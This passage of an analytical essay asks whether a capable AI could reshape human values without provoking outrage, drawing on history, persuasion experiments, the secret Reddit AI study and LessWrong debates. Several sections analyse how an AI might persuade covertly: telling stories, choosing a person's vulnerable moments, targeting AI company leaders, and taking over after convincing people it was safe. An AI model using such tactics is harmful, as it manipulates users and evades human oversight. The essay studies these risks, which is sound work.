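At this rate a congregation of 100 needed only about four more members a year, some of them babies, so miraculous preaching to crowds isn't needed to explain the growth. In the 1960s Stark helped study the first American followers of the Unification Church, a Korean religious movement. He saw that people joined when they had closer friends inside the group than outside it, and that lectures to strangers won hardly anyone. He thinks Christianity spread the same way, with some help from larger families and from Christians nursing one another through epidemics.

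Stark's figures illustrate what was possible. Nobody counted Christians in the year 40 or 300, so he chose a growth rate that connects two rough estimates. The last row also includes years when the state supported Christianity. Several emperors had persecuted Christians, but Constantine began to favour them after 312, and by the end of the fourth century his successors were banning pagan sacrifice. So persuasion converted perhaps a tenth of the population in 260 years, and state power helped convert much of the rest.

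Becoming a Christian changed people's values, including their standards about charity, sex and abandoning unwanted infants. Alerus's critic was right that founders of religions show how much words can change people. But Christianity's founder had only a handful of followers when he died, and the change took ten generations of people talking to others they already knew.

### Diamonds and soap operas

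Companies have changed customs much faster, usually when the custom required little of anyone. In 1938 the diamond company De Beers hired an American advertising agency, which gave diamonds to film stars, sent lecturers to high schools to talk about engagement rings, and in 1947 wrote the slogan "A Diamond Is Forever". *Have You Ever Tried to Sell a Diamond?* (Epstein, 1982) describes how De Beers repeated the campaign in Japan, where it presented diamonds as a sign of modern Western life. Fewer than 5% of engaged Japanese women received a diamond ring in 1967, but by 1981 about 60% of brides had one.

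Advertising was probably not the whole cause. Japanese incomes were rising fast, and arranged marriages were going out of fashion. In the United States, *Rings and Promises* (Brinig, 1990) dates the growth in demand to about 1935, before the campaign began. States were then abolishing a woman's right to sue a man who broke off their engagement, and an expensive ring gave her some security instead. The advertisers provoked no outrage, and they may have given a romantic meaning to something couples already had a practical reason to want.

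Brazilian soap operas showed small families because they were convenient for the plot, not because the network wanted viewers to have fewer children. The television network Globo spread across the country from the 1960s, and most of its audience watched its evening soap operas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) examined 115 of them and found that 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had only one. Brazilian women were having about six children each in 1960.

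Because Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, La Ferrara and colleagues could check whether births fell after it arrived. A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5% of the usual rate. The effect was larger among poorer women and among women well into their childbearing years. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no such effect. Parents also paid attention to the characters, since names from current soap operas were among the most popular baby names far more often in areas that received Globo.

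The average number of children per woman had fallen to about 2.3 by 2000, so soap operas can explain only a small part of the decline. Cities, schools and contraceptives must account for most of it. But viewers changed their behaviour on an intimate matter that bears on what people live for, and they did so without anyone arguing with them. The government had no policy of reducing births, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for part of this period. A priest who opposed small families could have argued against a state campaign for them more easily than against a love story.

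### The decline of cruelty

One of Alerus's critics cited Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) for changes in values on a larger scale. Crowds in early modern Europe enjoyed watching people burn cats and torment bears, and courts routinely used torture to get evidence. European states abolished judicial torture one after another from the mid-eighteenth century. Pinker attributes the long decline in violence to stronger states, to trade, which gives people a reason to keep each other alive, and to the spread of reading, which let people imagine lives unlike their own. Nobody planned this combination, and the people who built law courts or wrote novels mostly had other purposes.

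Pinker's critics question how much has changed. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, argue that the largest wars are so rare that several peaceful decades don't prove a lasting decline. In *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), historians led by Dwyer and Micale object that he relies on doubtful figures for earlier periods and pays too little attention to colonial violence. These objections weaken his claims about war more than his claims about burning cats. But people now kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, many of them kept in conditions that few customers would want to see. Some of the change may therefore be in how much suffering people can bear to see rather than in how much they will accept.

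The British campaign against the slave trade, which began in 1787, is probably the closest thing in history to a large moral change directed by argument. The campaigners published a diagram of captives packed into a ship, toured the country with witnesses, and persuaded many thousands of families to stop buying sugar produced by slaves. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. The planters and merchants who profited from the trade resisted for decades. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire and pay the slave owners £20 million.

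The campaign built on beliefs about brotherhood that most British churchgoers already professed. Its emblem showed a kneeling slave and the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" Slave revolts also helped convince Parliament that the system could not last. Even so, this episode counts against Alerus's idea that moralities last because they make societies successful. Slavery had lasted for thousands of years and was still making many people rich when the campaigns began to win.

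### Patterns and missing cases

Nobody in these episodes talked most of a population out of a broad value within a few years. Adults who changed quickly had lost a war, faced punishment, or changed only something narrower, such as a custom. Persuaders who relied mainly on words usually appealed to a value people already held, as the abolitionists did, or spread their message through friends over many lifetimes. Nazi schools also fit this pattern, since they influenced children most in districts that had already voted for antisemites.

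Resistance depended less on how much changed than on how people experienced the change. Officials told Soviet believers and German-American parents to give up something they loved, and those people could see who was responsible. Japanese couples and Brazilian viewers saw an attractive example that they could ignore. The examples angered hardly anyone, even though having fewer children changes a society more than losing German lessons does. Someone who wanted to change values without causing outrage would do better to offer an attractive example, as the soap operas did, than to give orders.

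But these cases are a biased sample, because failed attempts at persuasion rarely get into the history books unless a state as large as the Soviet Union made them. The Roman Empire had many small religious movements besides Christianity, and most left little trace. Advertising agencies don't publish their forgotten slogans. Anyone who looks only at the religions and brands that spread worldwide will greatly overestimate how powerful persuasion usually is, which is the mistake Alerus suspected his critics of making.

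The historical record also misses successful persuasion that went unnoticed. People who changed their minds without noticing any pressure will say they simply came to see things differently, and historians have little reason to doubt them. The De Beers campaign is famous largely because its advertising agency wrote down its plans and a journalist read them.

The successes missing from the historical record also make outrage look more common than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 100 gentle attempts to change people's values and 100 brutal ones, and that outrage followed 10 of the gentle attempts and 80 of the brutal ones, or 45% of the total. If historians recorded a tenth of the gentle attempts and nine-tenths of the brutal ones, they would have 100 cases, about 73 of which caused outrage. Their readers would conclude that people usually fight back, even though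 outrage followed fewer than half of all the attempts. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a careful AI's attempts would most resemble the gentle ones that nobody noticed.

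## What could a much more capable persuader add?

The AI in Alerus's thought experiment might be a far better persuader than any that researchers have tested. It doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, so people argue about it from analogies, trends and what they know about listeners, and they reach very different conclusions.

Some people believe that a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than humans at nearly everything, could talk almost anyone into almost anything. In *could a superintelligence out argue a doomer*, a LessWrong user asked whether it could change the mind of a "doomer", someone convinced that AI will destroy humanity. One reply said that it obviously could, because it could use invalid but extremely convincing arguments.

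A more developed version of this view compares the brain to a computer with terrible security. A hacker looks for inputs that the computer's designers never thought of, and an AI might search for such inputs to a person. Stubbornness would be no defence, because it is one more process in the brain that the AI could steer. People who hold this view often cite a game that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. He took the role of an AI locked in a computer and exchanged typed messages with people who had said that no AI could talk them into releasing it. Several of them released him, though he lost some of the later games. He never published the conversations, so nobody can check how he did it. The players also made only a single decision in a game, which is a much smaller change than a change in values.

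Others expect persuasion to have limited power, however clever the persuader. The LessWrong post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) attributes this view to the writer's friend, who thought there was mostly an "efficient market for power", presumably meaning that people have already tried the easy ways of gaining influence and society has adapted to them. An attacker can suddenly take control of software that was working normally, but people notice strange events and push back. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) write that existing attitudes and short attention spans have historically prevented lasting, large-scale changes of opinion, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. They add that exposure to messages varies far more than the messages' persuasiveness. A mediocre slogan that everyone sees may therefore achieve more than a brilliant argument that few people read.

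A third group thinks that a small advantage would be enough. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that dictators have taken over countries with only human abilities, and that an AI could back several ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected only gradual improvement, with defences improving too, but thought that small gains could still matter. One of his examples is a tool that makes an idea spread 10% better. Suppose each member of a movement recruits one new member on average before leaving, so the movement stays the same size. If the tool raises that average to 1.1, the movement will be about 117 times as large after 50 rounds of recruitment, provided that it doesn't run out of willing people and its rivals don't get the same tool.

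Katja Grace, who writes the newsletter world spirit sock stack, made a related argument in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*. She thinks that many AIs with odd values would do better to spread them openly than to hide them until they can seize power, as people often imagine, and that an AI that talks to billions of people a day could take its values for granted in conversation. In her example, an AI wants the world to contain more red vertical stripes near the letter X, so it designs a flag that people will like. She reckons that influence over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future, so the effort could be worthwhile even if the AI doesn't win everything.

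Much of this disagreement is about the AI's goal. Seizing a government requires a few well-placed allies, and spreading a taste for stripes requires a good design, but neither requires most people to change a broad value. Grace limits her claim to people's surface wants and allows that their deeper values may stay the same.

But an AI maximising well-being might need only surface changes. If the nurse comes to feel that a goodnight video call is as good as being home for bedtime, she can take the better-paid job and love her children as much as before. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Grace's post was more worried about an AI with total ambitions, such as one that would want people to spend all their time making stripes. An AI that aims to maximise the total of anything, including well-being, may have such ambitions.

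### Skill in a single conversation

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the best human persuaders are probably not at the limit of what is possible. If nature limited runners to 15 miles an hour, many good athletes would be bunched at that speed. Instead Usain Bolt stands out, so the limit is probably well above him. Alexander thinks the same is true of charm. He considers superhuman persuasion only weakly probable, and expects it to be a few steps beyond the best salesman rather than instant hypnosis.

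Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments allow a rough test of this argument, because their elite debaters were bunched together in skill. They detected no differences among the 56 debaters, although small differences would have been hard to detect with about 18 conversations each. The best of all 275 human persuaders shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. By Alexander's reasoning, the bunching suggests that the debaters had reached a limit. But the AI went well past it, so listeners could be persuaded further. The debaters were more likely limited by their typing speed, since the AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly as they did.

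Reading speed may be the next limit. The AI made a checkable claim about every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling adds about the same amount. Slowing the AI down had cut its claims to about a third and reduced its effect by about four points. Another tripling might therefore add four more, but the person would have to read a claim every eight seconds. A superintelligence could write at that rate but couldn't make the nurse keep up. To move her much further in one conversation, it would need better claims or a different method.

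For the gain from extra computing power in training, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted this line to their 2025 results:

extra shift = 1.59 points × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

A hundred times as much computing power would add about 3.2 points, and ten billion times as much would add 15.9. If the trend held that far, the practical limit on persuasion would be low.

But the line describes only models available by mid-2025, in short conversations with strangers, so it cannot settle what a different kind of system could do. Among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained for conversation in an identical way, the gain was 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in size. Among models that companies had refined by their own methods, it was 0.32, and the true figure could be anywhere from −1.2 to 1.9. Size therefore explained little about the most advanced models, and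 two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in size. An AI that remembered the nurse for years, planned a campaign and appeared on video as someone she likes would differ from these models in more than size. It might be far more persuasive than the line predicts, but the line's limits are not evidence that it would be.

Another argument for expecting slow progress comes from evolution. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that persuading others has long helped people survive and reproduce, while mathematics hasn't. Evolution should therefore have made humans much better at persuasion than at mathematics, and AI should overtake them in mathematics first. But the commenter doubted this conclusion because AI had done well on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds.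 Another commenter replied that such a forum rewards careful argument, which is a different skill from leading a cult. The experiments with debaters and canvassers likewise provide little evidence about the skills charismatic leaders have used to change their followers' lives.

### Knowing the listener

Another commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that an AI could build an accurate simulation of a person, try many arguments on it, and use whichever worked best. Someone objected that remarkable persuaders don't seem to work that way. The cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games. Daryl Davis, a black musician who befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, got some of them to leave by making it hard to reconcile their beliefs with knowing him. But the objector admitted having no real argument against the simulation approach.

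The 2025 experiments already used a crude version of this method, in which a second model picked the best of at least 12 replies. It helped the leading companies' models least, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

Choosing from more candidate replies would bring diminishing returns. Suppose the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve and the AI can judge each one perfectly. The best of 12 will be on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. A million candidates would gain only about three times as much as 12. In practice the AI would also make errors, and the reply it ranked highest would often be one it had overrated. Planning a whole conversation might achieve more than choosing one reply at a time.

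One tool Kokotajlo imagined was a message that makes its target switch sides in a conflict. He thought this presumably wouldn't work on humans but might work on AIs, because an attacker could steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something worked. A persuader can't experiment on the nurse this way, because nobody can copy her or restore her to how she was before a failed attempt. If an argument about bedtime annoys her, she will remember it the next time the subject comes up.

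The claim that an AI could persuade anyone of anything therefore depends largely on whether it could build a good enough copy of a person from what she says and does. It could learn a lot from millions of similar people, which Kokotajlo saw as a great advantage over human persuaders. From them it would learn how mothers of small children commonly react, but it would learn less about how this mother differs from the others unless she talked to it for years.

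### Talking to the same person again

Conversations cost an AI almost nothing, so a persuader that achieves little each time could simply keep trying. A simple model shows how much this might matter. Suppose a person discusses the same policy with an AI once a month. Each conversation moves her 12.9 points towards the AI's position, the immediate effect among people who took part in the ten-month follow-up, and 40% of whatever shift she has accumulated survives until the next month:

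shift before the next conversation = 0.4 × shift after the last one

shift after a conversation = shift before it + 12.9

| Conversation | Shift before it | Shift after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| Long run | 8.6 | 21.5 |

The shift stops growing once the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. At that point, it is 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points after each conversation and falls to 8.6 before the next. On these numbers, the AI would achieve most of the maximum shift within three months, and it would have to keep talking to her to maintain it.

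The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each conversation adds the full 12.9 points, even when she has already moved a long way and has heard the arguments before.
- The same share of the shift fades every month, however old the shift is.
- Nothing else influences her opinion of the policy in the meantime.
- Two figures from separate studies belong together. The 12.9 comes from the 2026 experiments, and the 40% is a rounded figure from the 2025 follow-up, which tested an older model.

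The ten-month results contradict the assumption about fading. If only 40% survived each month, a single conversation's effect would shrink to about 0.001 points after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9, and even the lowest plausible value, 0.4, is about 300 times too large. A slower steady rate doesn't fit either. To leave 1.9 points after ten months, about 83% would have to survive each month, which is roughly twice the share that remained after one month in 2025. (With 83%, the model levels off at about 74 points, so its answer is extremely sensitive to this number.)

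Most of the effect probably fades quickly while a small part lasts. Both follow-ups are consistent with 1.9 of the 12.9 points being permanent and the other 11 shrinking to about 30% of their size each month. If every conversation adds another 1.9 permanent points, the total never levels off. Just after the twelfth monthly conversation, the shift would be about 38 points, of which about 23 would be permanent. Given the uncertainty in the ten-month measurement, that permanent part could be anywhere from 5 to 40 points.

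The total effect then depends on whether the lasting parts add up. They might not, because someone who has heard the best arguments in January will hear weaker ones or repeats in February. And if the 1.9 comes from a few people who changed their minds for good, the AI would win over the most receptive people first and have less success with the rest.

For broad values, a more capable persuader would be starting from weaker results. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, shifts in value priorities had mostly disappeared by the next task. If no change lasts from one conversation to the next, the effects can't accumulate, even over a thousand conversations. But the experiment didn't test deliberate attempts to change people's values, which might have more lasting effects.

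### Trust

The AIs in these experiments were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not keep its lead over persuaders people already know and trust, such as a friend or a doctor. But an AI that had helped the nurse with her work, her tax return and her divorce might become a persuader she trusts. It would also get her attention more easily than a political campaign, which has to interrupt people. Hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to a chatbot every week.

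*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says that it would be much easier to persuade people to believe in a god who answers prayers than in one who doesn't. As evidence that AI can already change people deeply, it cites "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop during long conversations with chatbots. Some people with these delusions have ruined their lives for no gain. The post concedes that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that better models will affect healthier people too.

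These cases count against the idea that listeners are always too vigilant to be badly misled. They are weak evidence that an AI could choose a person and persuade them of a conclusion it had also chosen. If 500 million people use chatbots and one in 100,000 develops such a delusion, there will be 5,000 cases, and some of those people would have become ill anyway. An AI trying to change a whole population would also need to affect the other 99,999 of every 100,000 people.

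People might come to distrust anything they know an AI wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possible limit on persuasion but call the evidence for it weak, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. But such a label discloses only who wrote a message. Readers might be more worried to learn that the message was meant to make them care less about their children.

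### From one listener to a whole society

An AI might not need to persuade most people if it could persuade the right ones. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that the heads of AI companies will be early targets and unusually easy to persuade, because they tend to expect good things from AI and to be biased towards what they helped create. A commenter imagined a more modest case, in which a likeable AI brings together five people with different skills who trust one another because they all trust the AI.

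Such plans could be dangerous, but they would give the AI power without first changing most people's values. If one of its allies came to control schools and the police, the AI could then use environmental control, which has changed populations before. Another commenter on the post asked what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed humans to run civilisation. The reply was that it would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the building of robots and then take over. In that scenario, people lose control of their future even though their values haven't changed. A slightly superhuman persuader could therefore be a disaster even if Alerus was right about how hard values are to change.

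An AI could also talk privately with everyone in a country in the same week, which no human organisation has been able to do. If it changed the values of the nurse's friends and colleagues along with hers, they would no longer pull her back towards her old ones. In the earlier model of conformity, a value spreads by copying once more than half of people hold it. So temporarily raising that share from 40% to 60% might start a change that continues after the persuasion's effect fades, if people express the new value openly before then. No experiment has tested this, and it could fail if the nurse and her colleagues compared notes and discovered that the same assistant had been telling each of them that bedtimes don't matter much.

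### Would the AI be the only voice?

The repetition model assumes that nobody argues back. Kokotajlo thought that if all ideologies had equally good persuasion tools, the balance between them might not change. But he expected access to be unequal, which would lead to fewer and more powerful ideologies. He also thought people would use the tools on themselves to become more faithful to what they already believed. One commenter suggested the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave. That would make people's values harder to change, including for an AI.

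Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that competition would favour values people find attractive, so nobody could spread a desire to fill the universe with paperclips because rivals would offer something more appealing. Kokotajlo agreed about paperclips but saw no reason why attractive values should also be good ones. Competition would give less protection against an AI that maximises well-being, since it would promote values that leave people content, and contentment appeals to many people. The AI's strongest competitors might be advertisers, who need people to want more than they have.

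Who controls persuasive AIs matters as much as how many there are. Hackenburg and colleagues think that cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, repeats this hope, but his main conclusion is that those who control AI "can change society". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies with that control. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could hire the same AI, its supplier could still decide which positions it will argue for.

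Competition also protects people less if each of them listens to only one side. Suppose two AIs push in opposite directions with equal skill, each shifting people by 12.9 points per conversation. If everyone talks to both, the effects should roughly cancel out. If 60% of people talk only to one AI and 40% only to the other, the country's average moves by just 2.6 points, but the two groups end up 25.8 points further apart. People who rely on a single assistant for everything would be in one of these groups, and a survey that reported only the average would show little of the change in their views.

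A handful of dominant assistants might all push people in the same direction. A participant in Rahman and colleagues' experiment who tried all three companies' chatbots for a second opinion might have got the same push towards personal success from each.

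## When do people become outraged, and does outrage last?

Alerus expected people's anger to protect them from an AI that tried to change their values. For that to work, the outrage would have to be likely, large and lasting, because an AI that adds up everyone's well-being might go ahead if it expected the outrage to be very unlikely, widespread but mild, or intense but brief. Researchers have evidence on each condition, but hardly any of it concerns a deliberate attempt to change broad values.

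### The urge to resist

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm used the term *reactance* for the urge to recover a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe four steps. People believe they are free to do or think something, see a threat to that freedom, feel the urge to resist, and act on it. They may do exactly what the threat was meant to prevent, encourage others to do it, or turn against whoever made the threat. For example, when the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students who were now underage drank more.

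Since 2005, psychologists have mostly used questionnaires to measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about a message. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supports this approach. In a typical experiment, one group reads a message full of words like "must" and "should", while another reads a version with "perhaps" and "maybe".

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between threatening language and reactance. If reactions follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who read the forceful version of a message feel more reactance than the average reader of the gentle version, where 50% would mean no difference. The correlation between anger and persuasion was −0.23, so anger accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the differences in how far people were persuaded. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and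 colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Its results broadly matched Brehm's theory but varied a lot between studies.

Reactance in these experiments is also much milder than outrage. Researchers usually measure anger by asking people whether a message made them feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry. People irritated by a video about sugar are unlikely to campaign to have its makers shut down.

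Reactance also requires a person to know that she has a freedom and to see that something threatens it. The nurse knows she is free to choose her job, so she would probably bristle if an AI told her which one to take. But she may never have thought of caring about bedtime as a freedom, and if she slowly came to care less, she might see nothing to defend. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* used one of the standard statements for measuring a threat to freedom, "The message tried to manipulate me." A person can agree with it only if she suspects manipulation.

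*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) lists reluctance to change and concern about deception, alongside reactance, as reasons people resist. An AI could avoid provoking much of this resistance. It could stress to the nurse that the choice is hers, or tell her a story, since people argue less with stories, whose persuasive purpose is harder to see. It could also choose when to persuade her. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a controlling message provoked the most reactance among people who felt safe and certain, while people who felt uncertain showed no more reactance to it than to a supportive one. The nurse might therefore resist less during her divorce than in an ordinary week.

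Two other findings favour Alerus. People can feel reactance on behalf of others whose freedom is threatened, though more slowly, so anger may spread beyond the people an AI has tried to influence. *The reactive spiral* (2024) also offers preliminary evidence that reactance to one threat can make people angrier about an unrelated one. In that experiment, the earlier threat had no clear direct effect on what people intended to do, only an indirect one through their anger and attitudes. This is weak support for the idea that an AI's mistakes would accumulate.

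### Secret persuaders on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview without disclosing that they were AI. Users there award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider the opinion they posted. For each post, the AI wrote 16 possible replies, a second model chose the best one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. Some versions of the AI also guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. For this step, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

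The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that 18% of the AI replies using personal information earned a delta, compared with 17% of those without it, 9% of those imitating the forum's style, and 3% of human replies. These numbers deserve some caution, because the researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, which had since been deleted. A delta also shows only that someone has reconsidered an opinion, perhaps only in part, not that their values have changed.

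The most important result for Alerus's argument is that, according to the researchers, users never raised concerns during the experiment that an AI might have written the comments, even though the forum was full of people who enjoy finding flaws in arguments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators released and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession or a past trauma. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

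The outrage began only after the researchers disclosed the experiment. They told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the reaction. One moderator objected that the researchers had manipulated members instead of just observing them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Other critics worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to humans. In their announcement, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, the moderators also complained that the researchers had changed their method without asking the ethics commission again.

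Public anger achieved more than the moderators' private complaint had. The university had already formally warned the lead researcher, but it had told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. Within days of the announcement, Reddit had banned the accounts and its chief lawyer was preparing "formal legal demands". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

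Not everyone was angry. One reader of Retraction Watch's article asked why it mattered whether an AI had written the words if they had an effect. Another wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI became common in such discussions. The second reaction would be a bigger obstacle to a persuasive AI, because people who stop listening can't be persuaded on any subject.

### Facebook's experiment on moods

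Facebook had caused a similar scandal eleven years earlier. For one week in January 2012, it hid some of the positive or negative posts by friends in 689,003 users' feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. When people saw fewer positive posts, they used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

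People were furious that Facebook had secretly tried to alter users' moods, even though it had barely succeeded. The journal published an expression of concern about the lack of informed consent, a privacy group complained to American regulators, and Facebook introduced stricter rules for its research. But its number of monthly users rose from 1.32 billion in June to 1.35 billion in September.

Almost two and a half years passed between the experiment and the outrage, and again the public learned of the experiment only because the researchers wrote about it. An AI that was secretly changing people's values would have no reason to publish its results. Its developers might still discover what it was doing if they checked records of its conversations, but they would then have to tell somebody before the public could react.

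The size of the task does count against secrecy, however. Suppose that one person in 10,000 who meets a hidden persuader sees through it and says so convincingly. If people notice independently of one another:

chance that at least one of n people exposes it = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The chance that at least one person notices is about 14% with 1,500 people, 63% with 10,000, and above 99.99% with 100,000. An AI trying to change a whole country's values would therefore have to be almost impossible to recognise. But people may all miss the same things, in which case a larger population raises the chance of detection less. Others also have to believe one person's warning before it can cause outrage. A woman who said her assistant was turning her against her children's bedtime would have trouble proving it, especially if everyone else found their assistants helpful.

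### Does a label help?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten people believed the labels.

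Some people do resist an AI's arguments because it is an AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. Among the 474 people who explained why it had not persuaded them, some said the AI was untrustworthy or biased, and others said its evidence was thin. People gave these explanations afterwards, so distrust may sometimes have been an excuse for keeping a belief. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an openly labelled AI account on YouTube, whose developers thought the label had put some users off. One user resisted without any sign of outrage, replying "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and not responding again.

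Warning people about a persuader's intentions may work better than telling them its identity. Fransen and colleagues report that people argue back more when they are warned that someone intends to persuade them, especially if they have time to prepare. But warnings didn't protect the people who wrote with biased AI assistants, perhaps because suggestions that complete a sentence don't look like arguments to answer.

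### Disagreement and anger

Once people notice that someone is trying to persuade them, they might become more attached to their original view. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made this idea famous in 2010, when they found that some conservatives who read a correction to the claim that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. This is called the backfire effect.

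Evidence against people's views rarely makes them hold those views more strongly. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, showed more than 10,100 people factual corrections on 52 political issues and found none that reliably made them more convinced of the false claim. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no sign that opposing evidence pushed them the other way. The recent AI experiments fit this pattern, since almost half of the people who initially opposed a policy ended up supporting it. Alerus therefore can't count on people to react against unwelcome arguments.

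These results are consistent with the cases in which pressure did backfire, such as the bans on teaching German that Fouka studied. The participants in the backfire experiments read facts that they were free to ignore. Nobody punished them for disagreeing, took anything from them or pretended to be someone else. A person can be happy to hear an opposing argument and still be furious to learn that the friend who made it was paid to.

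This second kind of anger can become very large. In March 2018 a former employee revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about millions of Facebook users to target political messages. The consultancy closed within two months, and in 2019 American regulators fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking its promises on privacy. The British data protection regulator later concluded that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used methods that were already common. There is little evidence that its messages changed many votes.

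In all of these scandals, people were angry that someone had deceived them or used them without asking, and their anger did not depend on how much anyone had changed. Facebook had changed people's language by only one word in a thousand. This helps Alerus in one way, because even an AI that planned a tiny change in values could provoke great anger if people caught it lying. But an AI could also avoid much of the outrage by not lying and by letting people feel that they were choosing, as viewers of the Brazilian soap operas did.

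Even a large scandal may do little to most people's well-being. Facebook's monthly users rose from about 2.20 billion in March 2018 to 2.27 billion that September, despite a scandal and a campaign to delete the app. Some of those who stayed were surely angry, and some had no good alternative because their friends used Facebook. But someone can sign a petition against a company and still think about it for only ten minutes a week, and their total well-being depends mostly on how they feel the rest of the time.

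### Opposition that fades

Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre in January 2006, as a seven-month trial. About a third of residents supported the charge beforehand. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth during the trial. A narrow majority of the city's voters backed the charge in a referendum that September, and by 2011 about 70% supported it. The transport economist Jonas Eliasson, who worked on the scheme, noticed that many people who had changed their minds seemed to believe they had always supported it.

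Experiments suggest that such forgetting is common. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change*, had students read a one-sided text about whether spanking children works. Those whose beliefs changed tended to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been. A person who makes this mistake is unlikely to stay angry about the change, because she doesn't know it happened.

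People also come to accept what they can't avoid. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told participants about lower speed limits. Those who believed the limits might not come into force became more hostile to them, while those who believed the limits were certain became more favourable. Similarly, Rosenberg and colleagues describe how people who repeatedly fail to recover a freedom stop feeling reactance and give up. Both findings suggest that outrage is greatest while people still think they can prevent or reverse a change. An AI that seemed unstoppable might therefore face less anger than one that people thought they could switch off.

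Attitudes after same-sex marriage laws are more complicated. Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019), in *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Associated with Reduced Implicit and Explicit Antigay Bias*, used about a million responses to an online test of attitudes. Bias against gay people was already falling in the United States, and in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, it then fell roughly twice as fast. But 15 states had not done so when the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015, and bias there rose afterwards. (The respondents had chosen to take the test, and states that legalised early differed from the others in many ways, so the laws may not explain all of this.)

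People may accept a change more easily when they feel their own community made it. Acceptance can also weaken later. According to Gallup, 55% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage in 2021 but only 41% in 2025, even though the law had not changed for them in between.

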